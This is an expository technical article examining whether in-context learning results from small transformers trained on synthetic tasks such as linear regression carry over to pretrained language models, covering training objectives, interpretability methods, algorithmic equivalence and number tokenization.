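# Whether synthetic in-context learning findings transfer to pretrained language models

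## In-context learning in language models and in small trained-from-scratch transformers

In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task by using examples or other information in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a language model given a short list of French words with their English translations will usually translate the next French word, even if nobody trained it specifically to translate.

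Explaining this ability in a large language model is hard. The models have billions of weights, and their training text is so vast that a task which looks new may well have occurred in it. Many researchers therefore study much smaller models, which they train from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression, and a good deal of what the field believes about in-context learning comes from these. It is an open question which of the findings also hold in pretrained language models, meaning transformers trained to predict the next token of a large and mostly natural body of text. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models; a token is a word or a piece of one.)

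### Next-token pretraining and few-shot prompts

During pretraining, a transformer receives a stretch of text and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. This next-token objective has no separate term for learning from examples in the prompt.

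Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much in-context learning such training produces anyway. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. They kept the trained weights fixed and varied only the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only a plain-language instruction. A one-shot prompt added one demonstration (an input-output example), and a few-shot prompt included as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Every prompt ended with a query, the input whose output the model had to supply.

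One of their tasks was to recover a word after someone had put a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. A short prompt for it could look like this (the top line is the paper's own example):

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g.a/r!d e.n = garden
r!e/m.e m!b.e/r =
```

The right continuation is "remember". GPT-3 solved 8.3% of such queries with an instruction alone, 45.4% after one demonstration and 67.2% after a hundred. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the corresponding scores were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. Demonstrations add little on TriviaQA because the answers have to be in the weights already, whereas the rule for the garbled words is easy to pick up from the prompt. But GPT-3 failed to learn another simple rule, scoring below 1% at spelling reversed words forwards however many demonstrations it had.

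Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened with model size.

Demonstrations help, but it is less clear how. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 went from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 86.4% with several. Without demonstrations, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must be exactly one word and must end the sentence, so the examples may have conveyed only the answer's format. The garbled words are better evidence of learning, since GPT-3 could rarely solve them from an instruction alone and they seem unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though Brown and colleagues could not confirm that they never did. Their definition of in-context learning deliberately covers both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising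 one from training.

### Linear regression as a testbed

A researcher who chooses the training data can rule out some of these explanations. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer only on regression problems. For each problem, they drew a vector w of 20 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and a series of inputs x, also random vectors of 20 numbers. They computed the output y = w·x for each input by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The model received the pairs in order, but not w, and had to predict the output for each new input from the pairs before it.

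For a sequence with k + 1 inputs, the training loss was the average squared error over all the positions where the model had to give an output:

1/(k+1) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ [ M(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − w·xᵢ₊₁ ]²

Here M is the model's prediction. The term with i = 0 is for a prediction made with no examples, and later terms are for predictions made with progressively more. Training lowered the average of this loss over a stream of problems, each with a new w. Because w changes every time, remembering earlier values helps little, and the model can do well only by inferring the current w from the prompt. This direct training on sequences of input-output pairs from one family of tasks amounts to an in-context objective, which differs from the next-token objective of language models.

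The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new problems at each step, or 32 million problems in all. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues started with short prompts and inputs in which only 5 of the 20 numbers were non-zero, then gradually increased the prompt length and the number of non-zero values.

Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, is optimal for this problem and so is the natural baseline. With 20 examples, it can solve for all 20 unknowns in w, and its error is zero. With k examples, where k is fewer than 20, it can determine only part of w, and its expected error is 1 − k/20 on a scale where always answering "zero" scores 1. After ten examples, for instance, the expected error is 0.5. The transformer's error followed this curve closely, falling to 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

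The model could not have done this by recalling weight vectors from training. Garg and colleagues computed that even the best match among the 32 million vectors it was trained on would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the model's actual error. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, and it reached a similar error on new problems, although the best match in its training set would have given an error of about 0.5.

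The learned procedure did not always match least squares, however. When the examples all lay in one region of the input space and the query in another, the error at 40 examples rose only to 0.004. When the inputs were three times as large as in training, it rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have made no error. The model had learned to do regression on roughly the kind of inputs it was trained on. Garg and colleagues used the same method to train transformers on sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees, and these transformers matched or beat standard learning algorithms for those problems. They wrote that the extent to which such learning occurs in language models was "still open".

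### Other artificial tasks

A second family uses sequences of images and labels. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave a transformer eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either look for a matching character among the eight pairs or use in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored in its weights during training. Chan and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the in-context test, the characters were new and their labels, 0 or 1, changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not have stored the answer in its weights. In the in-weights test, the ninth character was familiar from training but did not appear among the eight pairs, so the model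 could not find its label in the prompt.

Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, have no division into demonstrations and query. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence, mostly with two or three symbols, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next symbol. The best prediction comes from counting which symbols have followed the current one so far. Suppose the only symbols are A and B, and B has followed A three times out of four. Then the best estimate of the probability that B follows the next A is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. The added 1 and 2 reflect that all transition tables were equally likely beforehand.

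Artificial languages are closer to natural text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced GINC, a small made-up language whose sequences come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each of these corresponds to a "topic" and produces visible tokens from its own chain of unseen states. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) instead uses regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Its models must work out the language from the strings in the prompt.

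### Why researchers use them

The main attraction of synthetic tasks is that researchers can calculate the best possible prediction at every point in a prompt, whereas no formula gives the best prediction for the next word of a news article. They use least squares for regression and the counting rule for Markov chains, then compare each of the model's predictions with the calculated one.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, stress that every test prompt is a new learning problem, so a model has to use the prompt rather than a memorised task. (The character-labelling design is a deliberate exception.) They also point out that someone who trains small models from scratch can change model size, length of training or quality of data while keeping the other two fixed, whereas two publicly available language models may differ in all three.

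Cost is another reason to study small transformers trained from scratch. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that all its GINC experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. Almost no one can afford to retrain GPT-3 with one property of the data changed.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* that most regression studies use transformers with fewer than six layers, trained on a different objective from language models, and that their conclusions may not carry over to larger models. Edelman and colleagues object that input-output pairs correspond only to few-shot prompting, which is one of many ways a model can use its context.

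### Looking inside a transformer

Many claims about in-context learning concern a model's internal computations as well as its scores. In a transformer, each position in the sequence has a vector of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Earlier layers pass results to later ones through this running sum, called the residual stream.

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head averages information from that position and the earlier ones, weighted by how much it attends to each, and adds the result to the residual stream. The regression transformer of Garg and colleagues has 96 heads, eight in each of 12 layers, while GPT-3 has 9,216. The two types that matter most for in-context learning are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and function vector heads, whose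 output carries a compact representation of the demonstrated task.

Researchers study what an attention head does by ablating it, which means switching it off and measuring what the model can no longer do. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while the model predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights dropped to chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, which suggests that the models needed the induction heads in particular. However, later layers may never receive an output of exactly zero in normal use, and this alone can cause errors. For that reason, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, replace a head's output with its average over many prompts.

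Activation patching instead copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what effect it has. Yin and Steinhardt record a head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task correctly. They then shuffle the answers among the inputs, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task, and insert the recorded output when the model runs on these prompts. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

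Both methods also work on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to see when a head takes on its role and whether the model's performance changes at the same time.

### Two measures that share a name

"In-context learning" has stood for two different quantities in this literature, and some apparent contradictions come from mixing them up.

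Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, use ten demonstrations per prompt and average over 19 language tasks.

Token-loss difference, which requires no tasks, is the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. It is large when the additional context makes prediction much easier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with the opposite sign as an "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt gave it the clearer name.

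The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy change differently as models grow. Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of roughly 0.4 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) in nearly every model they trained with more than one layer, from tiny ones to one with 13 billion weights. This means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Few-shot accuracy on most of GPT-3's tasks, by contrast, rose steadily with model size.

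The score is a difference between two losses, which explains much of this. If a small model had losses of 4.0 and 3.6 at the two positions and a large one had 2.5 and 2.1 (invented figures), both would score 0.4, although the large model's loss would be much lower at both positions. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Yin and Steinhardt report that, within one model, ablating a set of heads can lower one of the two measures and barely change the other.

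Synthetic testbeds differ in the same way. Regression error after a given number of pairs closely resembles few-shot accuracy, while the loss of a Markov-chain model, which falls as the sequence gets longer, is more like the token-loss difference. Findings from the two testbeds may therefore correspond to different measurements on a language model.

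## What it means for a synthetic finding to transfer

Suppose a small transformer trained on regression matches least squares, and a large language model also predicts well from number pairs in its prompt. Saying that the finding has "transferred" can mean at least five different things about the language model, and each needs different evidence.

| What the pretrained model shares with the small one | Evidence needed |
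|---|---|
| Behaviour: it does well and badly on the same kinds of prompt | Scores on comparable tasks, and how they change with more demonstrations |
| Function: it gives the same output for every prompt, including wrong outputs | Individual predictions on prompts where rival methods disagree |
| Internal parts: the same kinds of component do the work | Ablation and activation patching in the pretrained model |
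| Course of training: the ability arises in the same way | A series of checkpoints, plus altered training runs to show that one stage depends on another |
| Response to design: a change to the data, architecture or objective has the same effect | Pretraining runs that differ only in that change |

Anyone who can prompt a model can test claims about its behaviour and, within limits, its function. Testing the other claims requires access to its weights or checkpoints, or enough computing power to retrain it. Two models that compute the same function must behave alike, but otherwise none of these claims guarantees another.

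### Weights that exist and weights that pretraining produces

Much of the argument over transfer concerns gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Several researchers have proposed that transformers learn from a prompt in a similar way. On this view, the transformer's own weights stay fixed while its layers adjust a small implicit model held in the residual stream. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses about this:

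- For a given task, there exist some transformer weights with which in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.
- For any weights that result from pretraining, and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.

Researchers can prove the existence claim by writing down suitable weights by hand. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, did this for linear regression, and noted that their proofs give the size of network that suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) gave a simpler construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. For a query x, a single simplified attention layer computes

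(η/N) · Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Here W₀ is a starting guess at the linear function, N is the number of demonstrations and η is the step size. The first bracket is the guess's error on demonstration i, and the second measures how closely that demonstration's input lines up with the query. Apart from its sign, the total equals the change one step of gradient descent would make to the prediction for x.

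Shen and colleagues give several reasons why this is weak evidence about language models. The construction doesn't explain how training would arrive at these weights. The factor η/N is built into them, although N differs from prompt to prompt and may be zero. With vectors as long as those in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into an equivalent dense one.

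Training a transformer on regression does not show how a pretrained language model behaves either. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer, but only on regression problems. Pretraining produces weights that predict text well, and these may handle number pairs quite differently.

Training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using logic puzzles in simple English. Each puzzle has some facts, some if-then rules and a statement that either follows from them or does not. The researchers set the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, by hand so that its first layer parsed the text and each later layer applied the rules once. This model solved every puzzle that needed ten or fewer steps of reasoning.

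Zhang and colleagues then trained the same architecture on puzzles from a set of 560,000. On new puzzles generated the same way, its accuracy was 95.5% even at six steps, the hardest level. Accuracy at six steps fell to 57.3% when they generated the puzzles by choosing the true statements first and then adding rules to fit. They concluded that the model had learned statistical clues, such as the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to follow when there are more of them. The trained model computed a different function from the hand-built one, even though the two behaved almost identically on puzzles generated like the training set.

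Shen and colleagues state the claim about pretrained weights for every pretrained model and every task, so one counterexample refutes it. They accept that it may be too strong. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent produced different outputs in LLaMA-7B, but this leaves open whether some pretrained model does something like gradient descent on some tasks.

### Reading regression results as results about GPT

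*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, criticises the inference from von Oswald and colleagues' regression models to GPT. Its author had hoped that their paper would explain how GPT learns from examples, but found that it was mostly about very small transformers trained on regression. The post accepts the paper's main result, that a one-layer transformer with linear attention learns to compute one step of gradient descent when trained on such problems.

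The post's main objection is that GPT faces a different problem. A regression prompt contains the whole dataset, and the model has been trained to do only one thing with it, whereas "What is the capital of Germany?" could continue with "Berlin", another quiz question or a complaint about geography. GPT already has the answer in its weights, so the demonstrations mainly indicate which kind of continuation to give. It is also unclear how gradient descent would solve such a problem. According to the post, a theory of gradient descent in GPT would have to explain what internal model GPT fits, how it gets a loss function from ordinary language, which prompts trigger this process, and why training on next-word prediction would produce it.

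The match with gradient descent also gets worse as the small models become more realistic. The post compares sensitivities, meaning how much a prediction changes when the input changes slightly. For one linear layer, the sensitivities of the transformer and gradient descent point in exactly the same direction. With several layers, or with the softmax attention that real transformers use, they no longer match exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues recovered an exact match for some deeper linear models, but only with a variant of gradient descent that has an extra parameter to tune.

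But not all in-context learning is like the capital-city example. GPT-3's improvement on the garbled words, for instance, may well involve some kind of learning from the prompt. The regression experiments cannot show what kind, because they were not run on GPT-3.

### Why matching outputs rarely identify an algorithm

Testing the language model itself does not establish whether a finding transfers, because its answers may fit several algorithms equally well. For example, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Least squares fits a line y = wx by minimising the squared error, which gives w = Σxy/Σx² = 28/14 = 2. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, and with a penalty of 1 it gives w = 28/(14 + 1), or about 1.87. Nearest neighbour copies the output of the closest input instead of fitting a line.

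| Method | Prediction at x = 2.9 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5.8 | 20 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | about 5.4 | about 18.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6 | 6 |

If a test at x = 2.9 accepts any answer within 10% of the true value, nearest neighbour, ridge and least squares all pass. At x = 10, nearest neighbour is far off, but ridge and least squares still differ by less than 7%, and a model that makes small errors could be using either. Adding demonstrations makes these two harder to separate. If the series continues up to (10, 20), ridge gives w = 770/386, or about 1.995.

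Sometimes no query can distinguish two algorithms. For these three pairs, one step of gradient descent on the total squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 1/28, gives exactly w = 2, so it agrees with least squares at every x. Without (3, 6), the same step gives w = 20/28, or about 0.71, while least squares still gives 2.

A good test therefore starts with a list of rival algorithms and uses prompts on which they disagree, varying both the demonstrations and the query. It compares the model's answers with each algorithm's predictions as well as with the correct answers. A model that answers 6 at x = 10 is wrong, but its mistake is good evidence that it is copying from the nearest example.

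Akyürek and colleagues tested small transformers on regression problems whose inputs were vectors of eight numbers. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, so different methods can give different predictions. A 16-layer transformer followed least squares, which in such cases chooses the smallest weight vector that fits. When they added noise to the outputs, its predictions moved towards ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression even without noise, and one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Anyone applying the claim that "transformers do least squares in context" to a language model would therefore first have to specify which transformers and what data the claim covers.

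### Same answers, different computations

Some algorithms give the same or nearly the same answer on every prompt. On the three pairs above, gradient descent with a step size of 1/56 takes w from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. After ten steps it predicts 19.98 at x = 10, where least squares predicts 20. No realistic test of a language model's answers would distinguish the two methods.

Shen and colleagues' definition of "algorithmic equivalence" has the same limit, since it refers only to outputs. An algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning if a model updated on the demonstrations with that algorithm, then given the query alone, always produces the same output as the original model given the demonstrations in the prompt with the query. A mismatch disproves equivalence in this sense, but matching outputs would not show how the model computed them.

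To look for those steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks called probes to read quantities from a regression transformer's internal states. The probes recovered the sums of input-output products (Σxy in the example) from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12, the same order in which one would compute them by hand. But several regression algorithms use these quantities, and a probe can recover information that the model never uses.

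Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is a clear case where networks compute the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Both kinds of network they compared placed the numbers around a circle. A standard one-layer transformer then added the angles of the two numbers. A transformer whose attention was held constant instead took the midpoint of the two points and found which line through the centre it was on. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 both make 2, and both midpoints lie on the line from 1 to 7.

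Accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, which makes its line hard to identify. The midpoint method therefore gives the right answer a lower score. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention but not in the other.

Whether these count as two algorithms depends on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that both networks share. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and together the groups single out one answer.

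Even a full view of a network's internals may not establish which algorithm it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several different algorithms could pass the usual causal tests for the same network. For a language model, it is more realistic to show that one algorithm fits better than specific alternatives, at a stated level of detail, than to show that it is the only one that fits.

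### Internal parts, training and design

In-context learning can also develop when training does not follow its usual course. In ordinary pretraining, induction heads form abruptly while the loss drops sharply, and some researchers took this as the point where in-context learning in general begins. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained two billion-parameter language models on the same text. For one model, the loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens.

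That model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, and did not show the abrupt change. Yet it learned tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. On 34 such tasks, its final average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. The main comparison rests on one run of each kind, but it is direct evidence that a model can learn these tasks without the abrupt change.

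Strengthening an internal component of a model need not improve its behaviour. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short copying exercises to ordinary pretraining text, each made of 20 random tokens repeated once. They trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights, using the same amount of computation with and without the exercises. The exercises made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. When Sabry and Belz ablated the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop in performance. The extra activity had therefore not made the other models depend more on those heads. Showing that a language model relies on its induction heads requires ablating them as well as measuring their activity.

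Some design changes do affect pretrained models. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued training SmolLM2-360M, a small language model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, for another billion tokens under five conditions. All five used the same starting checkpoint, amount of computation and data order. When synthetic documents that define word endings replaced 3% of the sequences, the model passed both of the study's thresholds for in-context performance within about 50 million tokens. It reached neither threshold with the original documents, and two penalties on attention did not help.

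The synthetic documents came in two versions. One gave no example of a certain combination of endings and then gave the answer for it, while the other included an example, on another word stem, of every combination it tested. Models trained on either version reached the thresholds at the same step. Without the second version, it would have been easy to credit the gain to the missing combination.

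## How synthetic setups differ from language pretraining

A typical regression testbed differs from language pretraining in the following ways, any of which could change what a model learns from its prompt:

| | Regression testbed | Language pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the outputs in a series of pairs | Predict every next token |
| Prompt structure | Alternating inputs and outputs from one task | Documents that mix tasks without marking them |
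| Numbers | One vector per input or output | One or more tokens per number |
| Prior knowledge | One family of tasks | Facts, word meanings and many kinds of task |
| Scale and architecture | Often a few layers, sometimes with simplified attention | Dozens of layers with full attention |

Researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions, though often several at a time.

### The training objective

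Shen and colleagues write the in-context objective in a general form. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E [ ℓ( f(xᵢ), M_θ(x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xᵢ) ) ]

Here f is a random task from one family (a linear function, for instance), M_θ is the model's prediction, ℓ measures its error, and E stands for the average over tasks and inputs. For a text with tokens u₁ to u_T, the next-token objective is to minimise

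− Σⱼ₌₁ᵀ log p_θ(uⱼ | u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

averaged over all training texts, where p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

The first formula counts only predictions of the outputs, while the second counts predictions of every token, so a language model given a list of number pairs also has to predict the inputs, even if nothing before them determines what they are. Shen and colleagues add that a model trained with the in-context objective adapts to a fixed structure, a series of pairs followed by a query.

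The loss function usually differs too. Regression testbeds use squared error. If an output is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 6, which never occurs. Next-token loss is lowest when the model gives each value half the probability. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model on numbers written as digits and found that it matched or beat standard methods at fitting irregular distributions. So a language model's most likely answer need not be close to the average that a regression transformer learns to output.

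Lee and colleagues changed the objective and the data together. They trained 13 architectures on synthetic tasks, then trained larger versions to predict the next token of TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The architectures that did best on the synthetic tasks, including two transformers, also had the largest token-loss differences on the stories. The match was only rough, though, because S4 and H3, two designs without standard attention, had almost the same token-loss difference even though S4 did worse than H3 on the synthetic tasks.

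### Prompt structure

The text that language models train on contains very few examples laid out as input-output pairs, as *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) notes. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) asked which tasks a model can learn from sentences that are not laid out as demonstrations.

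A model can learn some word-pair tasks in context simply because the two words often occur together in its training data. Wibisono and Wang studied continuous bag of words (CBOW), an older type of language model that predicts a missing word from the average of the other words' vectors, ignoring their order. Each training sentence contained one pair, such as a country and its capital, among unrelated words. They proved that this model can complete a prompt like "Ghana Accra Nigeria Lagos China" with "Beijing" if the prompt is not too long. With ten pairs, 20 unrelated words and eight-word sentences, their formula gives a limit of three demonstrations. With more, the query word has so little weight in the average that the model predicts an unrelated word.

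This is in-context learning in format only, because the query alone already points to the right capital and the demonstrations only hinder the prediction. The proof also assumes squared error. When Wibisono and Wang switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, accuracy fell to zero if every sentence contained a pair. It returned to nearly 100% when half the sentences contained no pair, a mix closer to real text.

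Demonstrations become useful when each country is paired with both a capital and a currency. CBOW always chose correctly between the two if some training sentences contained two pairs of the same kind, because capitals then occurred alongside other capitals. If no sentence contained more than one pair and the unrelated words didn't help distinguish capitals from currencies, it was right only about half the time.

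Wibisono and Wang also tested a pretrained model, LLaMA 2, by giving it six country-capital pairs followed by a seventh country. It gave the right capital 96% of the time when the capital was the country's largest city, but only 58% when it was not. Three of the six example capitals were not their country's largest city, so the task could not be "name the largest city." The gap is consistent with word frequency influencing the model's answers, although they stress that their CBOW proofs do not show how transformers learn.

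Transformers are more sensitive to word order than continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) models. Wibisono and Wang generated sentences in which a country's three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country, while its capital could appear anywhere in the sentence. After five demonstrations, a five-layer transformer got 99% of the codes right but only 7% of the capitals. CBOW got 79% of the codes and 65% of the capitals right.

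Some tasks require information about position. In sequences of the form *abca*, the last token repeats the first, so predicting it requires knowing whether *a* or *b* came first. A one-layer transformer got 30% right without position information and 100% with it. A five-layer transformer without explicit position information got 89%, because later layers can recover the order from what earlier ones compute. But all these models scored zero when the test sequences began with tokens that had never come first in training.

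Wibisono and Wang trained one-layer transformers on sequences like *abacdc*, which have two blocks with the same pattern, and tested them on new combinations of tokens. With the best positional encoding, accuracy was 97% to 100%. When they added noise by inserting one irrelevant token at a random place in each training sequence, accuracy fell to zero. It stayed at 95% or more when they inserted three irrelevant tokens together without breaking up either block.

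The placement of the irrelevant token in the training data helps explain the zero. It could go anywhere except at the end, so if the first five tokens were *abacd*, with no irrelevant token among them, the sixth had to be irrelevant. The test prompts were five-token sequences of this kind, so a model that had learned the training data perfectly would predict an irrelevant token next.

Every transformer Wibisono and Wang tried failed at two other tasks. In one, all the training sequences had the form *abacdcefe*, and the test prompt showed a different repetition, *abb cdd ef*, which should continue with *f*. The models repeated *e* instead. In the other, related words always stood at opposite ends of a six-word training sentence, and the models could not complete a prompt that put them side by side. Both failures show that a model can be trained on related words that appear together in every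 sentence and still not learn to use them in a prompt. They don't show that a large language model would fail at the same tasks, because web text is much more varied, and Wibisono and Wang list their small scale and ungrammatical sentences as limitations.

Other researchers kept the pairs but trained on more than one kind of task. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports on transformers trained on a mixture of ordinary linear functions and sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. At first, the models used ordinary least squares for both, which ignores sparsity. They learned to handle each type properly only after longer training without the usual progression from easy to hard problems. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) reports that training on several families of functions together shortens the early period in which the loss hardly falls, so this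 plateau may partly result from single-task training.

### How numbers reach the model

A regression transformer receives each number's value directly as an entry in a vector. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a typical encoding, in which an output y becomes the vector (y, 0, …, 0) and an input vector x becomes the single vector (0, x). The vectors for 12.75 and 12.76 are therefore almost identical.

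A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary and has to learn how their values are related. docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of a tokenizer library, gives the rules by which several models split text. GPT-4's tokenizer groups up to three digits from the left, while the one for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, two generations of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, separates every digit:

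| Number | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.75 | `12` `.` `75` | `1` `2` `.` `7` `5` |
| 127.5 | `127` `.` `5` | `1` `2` `7` `.` `5` |
| 1275 | `127` `5` | `1` `2` `7` `5` |

In GPT-4's version, the token `127` stands for 127 in the second row and for 1,270 in the third. GPT-3's tokenizer is even less regular. Gruver and colleagues found that it splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split.

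Differences in how numbers are tokenized can have large effects on arithmetic. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested OpenAI's March 2023 models on adding numbers of seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas, which makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well as commas when they grouped digits from the right, but separators that kept the left-to-right groups did not help, so the gain did not come from the extra tokens.

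GPT-3.5's mistakes fit this explanation. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so grouping digits from the left splits it at different place values. On problems like this, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong.

No number format is best for every model. Gruver and colleagues found that putting spaces between digits improved GPT-3's forecasts of time series because it made each digit a separate token. The same spaces made LLaMA 2's forecasts worse, because its tokenizer already separates digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that most newer models did arithmetic about equally well with or without formatting such as commas. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model tested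 that gives each digit its own token.

Predicting from examples seems less sensitive to how the numbers are written. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that GPT-4 still ranked above many standard regression methods when its inputs and outputs had five decimal places instead of two. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of numbers to classify and found no difference between one, four and eight decimal places. They count this as evidence that tokenization did not cause its poor results. However, rounding shortens a number without changing the rule for splitting it into tokens, so the test mainly rules out length as the cause. Small errors also matter less in classification and approximate regression than in addition, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

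Garnelo and Czarnecki projected 31 datasets onto different numbers of columns, and Claude was the only one of nine methods that got worse as columns were added. Extra columns are a harder problem in text than in a synthetic testbed. A regression transformer receives an input of 20 numbers as one vector, but written as text, 20 numbers like 12.75, separated by commas, take about 80 tokens for GPT-4 and 120 for Qwen. It is unknown whether this explains Claude's decline.

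Tokenization affects the outputs as well as the inputs. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, varying input and output tokenization separately. With either input format, models that wrote their answers digit by digit learned reliably, while models that had to produce the whole answer as one token often did not. Some single-token models still learned to add well. Among the best checkpoints, models with digit inputs and whole-number outputs got 98.9% of the sums right, against 98.6% for models with whole-number inputs and digit outputs.

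Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal states just before the answer. The probes could recover only the next digit in models that wrote numbers digit by digit, but all three digits in models that wrote whole numbers at once. A regression transformer also has to produce its whole answer in one step, so a researcher who looks for a complete least-squares prediction inside a language model may find only its first digits.

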